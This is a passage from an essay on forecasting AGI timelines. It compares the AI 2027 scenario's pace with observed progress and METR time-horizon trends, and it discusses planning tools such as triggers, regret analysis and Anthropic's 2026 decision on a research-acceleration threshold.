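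The differences between tasks are more informative than the total. AI was far ahead of the forecast in mathematics but only matched it in organising parties. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the list probably overstates AI's progress on ordinary work.

### *AI 2027* and its pace

The AI Futures Project scores its scenario with one number, the pace of real progress divided by the pace in the story. As reported earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 65% in February 2026 and 75% in July. A pace can be turned into new dates by stretching the whole path from the day of publication:

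new date = publication date + planned time ÷ pace

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arriving in December 2027, after 32 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these intervals would be 32 and 49 months.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
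| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

Later events are delayed more. At a 65% pace, the first event slips by 11 months and the second by 17. The calculation also assumes that the pace measured in 2025 and 2026 will hold in 2027, when the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't fully accept that assumption. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and used their model to move the stretched period from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

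The single number also combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue in February was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the curve the group had meant to publish, or 66% when compared with the one it published by mistake.

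The method of averaging matters about as much as the data. In February, averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, but the group had by then dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Some of the apparent speed-up since February may come from that change.

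A multiplier can't represent a predicted event that doesn't happen. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that has occurred. The group's biggest numerical error was that it greatly overestimated how many people would name AI as an important problem. The AI Digest group made a similar error.

By November, progress was behind the scenario's schedule on average, but ahead of it in how much AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that this speedup had reached a level the scenario didn't predict until five months later. In February they had scored it as behind schedule. The speedup matters more than the average because it drives the scenario's events in 2027.

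Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to using this evidence to move the later dates earlier. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything, because it may need real-world data that takes time to collect. Being early on the first step is not evidence of how long the second will take, but forecasters who apply one multiplier to the whole path assume that it is.

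### Do rates beat dates?

The best general evidence for extrapolating rates comes from the 2022 tournament, where a simple rule that extended the current trend beat individual forecasters. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't outperform the trend rule. This result covers all 38 questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly, so it can't show that trend lines are better for AI in particular.

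For AI, a forecaster also has to decide which trend to extend. When Cotra made her January forecast, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, for a model released in November 2025. The long-run trend was slightly under two doublings a year, and there were some signs of a faster one. She forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

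| Basis | Mid-September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 13 hours | 18 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 27 hours | 48 hours |
| Cotra's median | | 24 hours |
| Reported | About 40 hours | |

The recent trend did much better than the long-run trend but was still too slow. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the long-run trend was off by a factor of three. By March, Cotra had abandoned her forecast and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months from 40 hours in September, it will end the year at 70 to 80 hours, so her new guess may be too high.

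Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the slower and faster trends, and the actual results followed the faster one. He also misjudged the scale on which test scores grow. Near the bottom of a test, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. Someone who expects scores to rise by a fixed number of points each year will forecast far too little progress.

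Even on the right scale, a forecast depends on which data it uses. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone extended the growth in the odds on FrontierMath for another year. If they measured that growth from the 2% record of late 2024, they would have forecast 96% for the end of 2026, which now looks very accurate. If they measured it from o3's 24%, announced only weeks later, they would have forecast 60%.

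Forecasts of rates have done better than forecasts of dates where a measured series exists and the forecaster notices changes of pace quickly. Relying on recent data works better when progress is accelerating, but it will produce forecasts that are too fast if growth in computing power slows in the next few years. For an event such as the first solution of a famous problem, there was no series to extend, so the researchers who forecast 2054 relied mostly on intuition.

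### How far to trust the scores

Most of these results cover less than two years, and scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If AI passes the level forecast for the end of 2026 in April of that year, the forecast is already known to be too slow, but a forecast that is too fast can't fail until the deadline. This would have affected both Cotra, who scored her predictions in March and August, and Todd, who scored his in October. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, for example, looks too high but hasn't failed yet.

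The questions also overlap, since one better model raises scores on many tests at once. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. If they were correlated, it could be as high as 1 in 43. The forecasts were poor either way, but they look far worse if the four misses are treated as separate errors when they largely share a cause.

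Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all graded their own forecasts. They were open about their misses, so bias in their own favor is probably a smaller problem than the choice of what to count, as the averages for *AI 2027* show. Forecasters' stated ranges are worth scoring as well as their best guesses. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his range. On one of Carlini's questions, about programming contests, no possible answer fell inside more than half of the 90% ranges.

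A good short-term record is also little help in judging whose long-term forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI early scored about the same as those who expected it late.

One tournament question about AGI itself, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, the result will hardly separate the two groups, since superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts 91%.

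## Planning: which decisions need a date, a rate or a warning sign

We can't yet tell from short-term forecasting scores whose AGI date is right, so planners have to act before they know. Many decisions hardly depend on the date. An office manager who can cancel a chatbot subscription next month gains nothing from knowing whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2049. But a university that wants to train more AI safety researchers will wait five years or more for the first of them, so it needs some idea of how likely AGI is to arrive before then.

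### Sorting decisions

Whether a planner needs a date, a rate or a warning sign depends mostly on lead time (how long it takes to get ready once the decision is made), how easily the planner could undo the decision, and whether it would be worse to act too early or too late. The entries below are rough judgements, meant to show how to sort decisions by these factors.

| Decision | Lead time | Easy to undo? | Costlier mistake | Most useful evidence |
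|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to an AI tool | Days | Yes | Neither | How well it works today |
| Set up a public team to test new models for dangerous abilities | A year or two | Fairly | Being late | Little: start now |
| Impose expensive safety rules on AI companies | Months to years | Partly | Depends on the rule | A rate, to set a trigger |
| Pay for mass retraining | Years to set up, months to expand | Mostly | Being late | Observed job losses |
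| Train a generation of researchers | Five years or more | Hardly | Either | The full spread of dates |

The case for the testing team doesn't depend on an AGI forecast, because the team costs little and would be useful for the models that exist now. The university can't wait for a warning sign, because fewer than five years might remain once the sign appeared. It also can't easily reverse its choice, so it needs probabilities for many different years.

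### What an earlier start is worth

Forecast B, one of the two invented forecasts compared earlier, gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Suppose a government plans a three-year programme that must be ready before AGI arrives. If the programme begins at the end of 2027, it finishes at the end of 2030 and has a 35% chance of being late. If officials treat the 2032 median as their deadline and begin at the end of 2029, the chance of being late rises to 50%.

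If being late means a loss of 100, the expected loss is 35 with the earlier start and 50 with the later one. Starting two years earlier therefore reduces the expected loss by 15, but the government spends the money sooner and designs the programme knowing less about the AI it is preparing for. If those drawbacks amount to more than 15, the later start is better, even though it has a 50% chance of being late.

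Under forecast A, which puts less probability on the early years, the same earlier start is worth 30. Starting earlier only helps if AGI arrives between the two finishing dates, and the chance of that is 30% under A but only 15% under B. So someone who expects AGI soon doesn't always have more reason to hurry a particular project.

The calculation also assumes that a late programme is worthless. If a late programme would still prevent 60% of the harm, the loss from being late is 40 instead of 100, and the earlier start is worth only 6. People sometimes forget this and drop a good project because it would peak a year after their median date for AGI. They lose what the project would have achieved before its peak, and everything it would have achieved if AGI came later than the median, which has an even chance of happening.

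### RAND's advice to governments

The 2026 RAND review ends with planning advice, mostly for American officials. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around one date. Officials would pick AI futures that are plausible and consequential but have received too little preparation, then work out how to respond to each.

Sarma and colleagues prioritize measures that help no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise inside government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't. Officials who choose one of these should state which timeline they are assuming and revisit that assumption as evidence comes in.

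The review also matches different policies to different evidence:

- *Security* measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do. A model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so officials need access to models before release. Here they should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- *Support for research, infrastructure and training* should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
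- *Labour policy* can respond to observed effects, such as job losses and changes in wages.

Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes, portable benefits and room in the budget for higher unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so an official who waits for job losses before starting will be late. Labour policy therefore involves two decisions, one to build the system now and another to spend heavily through it once people start losing jobs. Even a finished system might fail if AI replaced a large share of office workers within a few months, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain them for.

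Sarma and colleagues also rate the evidence that planners might use:

| Signal | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High |
| Capital investment | High |
| General movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium |
| Specific predicted dates | Low |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date, so compute's rating doesn't show that it predicts AGI well. Compute trends are a strong signal of how much computing power companies will have. Turning that into a date requires a guess about how much computing power AGI needs, and the medians of Cotra's anchors differed by 13 orders of magnitude. The high rating for changes in forecasts seems generous, since many forecasters read the same news and borrow from one another's models.

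A three-year programme that starts in December 2026 will finish in December 2029. That would be too late to be useful if AGI arrives in 2027, but just in time if it arrives in 2030. It is therefore hard to accept the review's footnote that calls the difference between these two dates "a distinction of limited operational consequence".

RAND discloses that large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised the text. That process missed some errors. The review mixes up definitions of HLMI and repeats the finding that experts' AI predictions look like those of non-experts, which Grace had shown to be wrong ten years earlier. People make such mistakes too, but the three companies that built the models have a large stake in the subject, and Sarma and colleagues themselves want forecasting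 institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Readers can judge the planning advice on its reasoning, but they should check the review's facts against the original sources.

### The case for triggers

A trigger is an observable result that a planner picks in advance as the signal to act or to reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two examples: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would mean that plans built on long timelines need revision. The case for relying on triggers like these has five premises:

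1. Nobody can date AGI well enough to act on the date alone.
2. Some measurable sign will appear before the danger does.
3. The time between the sign and the danger is longer than the response takes.
4. People will respond when the sign appears.
5. Waiting for the sign costs less than acting now.

The wide spread of informed forecasts supports the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on the danger. METR's time horizon mostly measures software skills, so it might give warning of automated AI research but would be much less informative about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. These measures are closer than test scores to the events that planners worry about. They would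 make better triggers if several companies published them regularly and calculated them in the same way.

Planners can check the third premise with arithmetic if the sign grows at a steady rate:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a response takes 24 months and the danger begins when AI reaches a 2,000-hour time horizon, about a working year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times during the response, so the response has to start by the time the horizon reaches 2,000 ÷ 2⁶, or about 31 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double only 3.4 times, and the response can start when the horizon reaches about 186 hours.

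| Time the response takes | Trigger if the horizon doubles every four months | Trigger if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 707 hours | 1,104 hours |
| 12 months | 250 hours | 610 hours |
| 24 months | 31 hours | 186 hours |
| 36 months | 4 hours | 57 hours |

The best reported horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026. At the faster rate, this planner's trigger has already passed, and a 24-month response that began in December 2026 would finish about four months too late. At the slower rate, the trigger is still about a year away. The warning time from RAND's example of software projects lasting several weeks also depends on the rate. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, AI would reach that length 19 months before the danger at the faster rate, which is too late for a 24-month response, and 32 months before it at the slower rate, which is early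 enough.

A planner who doesn't know the rate has to choose between the risk of finishing too early and the risk of finishing too late. With a 31-hour trigger, the response finishes 18 months earlier than necessary if the horizon doubles every seven months. With a 186-hour trigger, it finishes ten months late if the horizon doubles every four months. The lower trigger is better when being late is much worse than being early.

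METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so in February nobody could have been sure whether AI had already passed the 31-hour trigger. Results also take time to appear and officials take time to decide, and if these delays add five months, the trigger at the faster rate falls from 31 hours to 13. The 2,000-hour danger level is invented, and a real planner would have to defend their own number. An error in that number matters less than it seems, because halving it brings the danger forward by only one doubling time.

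The best remedy is often a faster response. If the government does the first 12 months of work in advance, for example by drafting the rules and hiring inspectors, the trigger at the faster rate rises from 31 to 250 hours. That gives the planner another year to see whether the trend continues before doing anything expensive.

### Will anyone respond?

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but doubt the fourth premise. AI has already passed professional examinations, saturated tests that researchers expected to last for years, and reached consumers very quickly. None of these milestones changed policy dramatically by itself. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They therefore recommend that triggers prompt officials to reassess their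 plans, rather than act as "trip wires" that automatically set off a fixed response.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because few governments had committed to any response when a model passed a bar exam. A better test would be a threshold with a response written in advance, a named person who has to decide, and a deadline for the decision. AI companies' safety policies come closest to this.

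They also show how a response can change before AI reaches the threshold. Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it adopted a version that separates its own plans from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. That may be right, but a planner who had relied on the old commitment would have lost it before AI reached the most serious thresholds.

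The fifth premise fails whenever acting now requires few resources. For example, there is no good reason to wait until AI models reach a time horizon of 31 hours before hiring a few people who can test them. Triggers are most useful for responses that would do real damage if taken too early, such as strict limits on training new models.

### Anthropic's threshold decision

In November 2026 Anthropic acted on a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and it did so on the basis of a forecast. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), there are two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

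- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

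Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed it by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

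The company's filing for its share sale then went through three versions in just over two weeks:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last of these, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model itself didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the safety report covers a single model and the decision is based on the direction of the research.

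The main argument for acting on expected progress is that the evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores reflect the quality of research from some months ago. If it takes six months of results to establish that progress has doubled, the company will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, and any safeguards it delayed until the speedup was confirmed will be that much further behind.

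However, outsiders have to take a private forecast largely on trust, whereas they can examine an observed speed-up. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but couldn't pass them on because of Anthropic's redactions. If a rule lets a company act on its expectations, the company can also delay acting by expecting less. Anthropic raised the alarm early, so that worry doesn't apply here, but another company with the same rule might behave differently.

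A company that acts on a forecast will sometimes act too early, so it matters how much it would lose by doing so. Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, checking its models' behaviour systematically, and finding weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than outside bounty hunters can. Most of this would be worth doing even if the acceleration never came. The plan doesn't require the company to stop training more capable models. If it did, the company would lose far more by acting on a mistaken forecast, and would have good reason to demand stronger evidence.

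Some of these measures had long lead times. In May, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its security research from 15 May to 30 September so that it could put the people and money into other security work that it thought would do more good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished its system for finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months early. It had set that goal in February, so the work took under eight months. If Anthropic had started in November and taken as long, the system would have been ready in mid-2027.

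Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also says the company once saw its thresholds as potentially important moments for the industry, when it could use its evidence to urge other developers and governments to take precautions too. On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A paragraph in a long securities filing is an odd place to warn others, though the company has promised further reports.

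### Plans that work under several forecasts

Triggers help a planner who knows what to watch and roughly how fast it is changing. Some planners have neither, only several forecasts that they can't choose between. Robust decision-making is a method for this situation. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which dealt with long-term policy in general. It reverses the usual order of analysis. Instead of agreeing on probabilities and then finding the best plan for them, analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails:

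1. List the possible plans, the uncertain quantities and the results that matter.
2. Use a computer model to see how each plan does in hundreds or even millions of combinations of the uncertain quantities.
3. Look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them, even if it is the best in few.
4. Find out what the bad cases have in common.
5. Change the plan to deal with those cases, often by adding a sign to watch for and a step to take if it appears.

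Analysts often compare plans by their *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future. The earlier choice between a quick project and a slow one is a small example. Under forecast A, the quick project had an expected value of 0.95 and the slow one 0.50. Under forecast B, the quick project had 0.80 and the slow one 1.75.

| Choice | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
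|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slow project | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret should choose the slow project. On the same numbers, choosing the quick one would require believing that forecast A is more than 68% likely to be right. It is much easier to debate whether A is that likely than to debate the year AGI will arrive.

The method's weakness is that its answer depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add a third forecast, in which AGI is certain to arrive between 2029 and 2036. The quick project, ready in 2028, would then always be in time, while the slow one, ready in 2036, would never be, so its largest regret would rise to 1. The quick project would become the better choice, even if hardly anyone believed the new forecast. Analysts who decline to give probabilities must still judge which futures belong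 in the table. Testing plans against many futures and looking for patterns of failure, as Lempert and colleagues recommend, is safer than relying on one worst case, but analysts must still choose which futures to test.

### Would narrower timelines change decisions?

Some people who work on AI policy doubt that better AGI forecasts are worth much more effort. They think most of the useful work is the same whether AGI is five or twenty years away. Governments need competent staff, companies need to assess risks more rigorously, and researchers need to make progress on safety. They also doubt that a more precise date would help people prepare. A plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile already. And developers who correctly expected language and image models to improve greatly between 2020 and 2022 still had to study each system once it existed, because they couldn't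 foresee many of its risks.

Others reply that several large decisions depend on when AGI arrives. The date affects which American administration will make the most important choices about AI, and so which politicians are worth persuading. It also affects whether a student should spend five years on a doctorate, whether a donor should give now or save, and whether the first AGI will resemble today's models closely enough for today's safety research to apply to it. Forecasts also matter outside the field, because an official with many other problems may need some evidence that AGI could come soon before giving it any time.

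The two projects show that both sides can be right. Suppose a planner thinks forecasts A and B are equally likely. Without more information, the slow project is the better choice, with an expected value of 1.125. Learning which forecast was right before choosing would raise the expected value to 1.35, so the information would be worth 0.225, a fifth of the slow project's expected value.

That result depends on the slow project doing five times as much good as the quick one. The information can change the decision only if the slow project does between about 2.3 and 9.5 times as much good. Outside that range the information is worth nothing, because the same project is better under both forecasts. For example, the slow project would be better if it did ten times as much good, and the quick project would be better if the slow one did only twice as much.

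The dispute is therefore partly about how many real decisions fall in that middle range. Those who doubt the value of forecasts tend to think of policies that are clearly worth doing, while their opponents tend to mention careers and large budgets, where the options are more evenly matched. Sarma and colleagues add that planners can also use forecasting research to decide what to watch. For example, a better estimate of the doubling time would help someone set a trigger even if the range of AGI dates stayed as wide as before.

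### Should plans favour an early arrival?

One argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe, whereas preparing now for AGI that arrives in 2050 would mean paying early for testing facilities and expert staff that are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Many preparations would take longer than that, so Sarma and colleagues argue for starting immediately with the quickest ones.

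They also give the case against precaution. Money that governments spend on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Rules that come too early may favor large companies that can afford to comply, keep out start-ups and open-source developers, and concentrate power over AI. They may also block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. And if a small chance of catastrophe justifies one precaution, it can justify almost any, so the asymmetry doesn't help a government decide when to stop.

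Ord objects that people who already specialise in AI risk may be neglecting long projects. In Forethought's essay he gives two examples from his own life. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to gain more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done by donating alone. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, and Ord didn't know what he was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

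These examples show how much a long project can achieve, but not how often one succeeds. Ord naturally remembers the organisation that grew and the field that caught on, but many other long projects must have failed. A fair comparison would also count those failures and the quick projects that people gave up to work on long ones.

How much to favour preparing for early arrival also depends on how much more good that work does. Forecast B gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and a 35% chance that it arrives after 2036. A dollar that helps only in the first case has to do 1.75 times as much good as one that helps only in the second to match its expected benefit. Ord acknowledges that this could easily be true while few people work on AI safety. But each extra dollar probably does less good than the last, so the advantage should shrink as more people prepare for an early date.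 This is a reason to divide money between preparing for early and late arrival, and a donor who knows that most others are preparing for 2028 has a good reason to fund slower work.

Legislators can pass a strict rule early but have it apply only to models above a stated level of capability. They would then finish the slow work of drafting and debating the rule before anyone needed it, and companies wouldn't have to comply until their models reached that level. The rule would still have to name the right capability, though, and one drafted in 2026 might describe a kind of AI that nobody is building in 2035.
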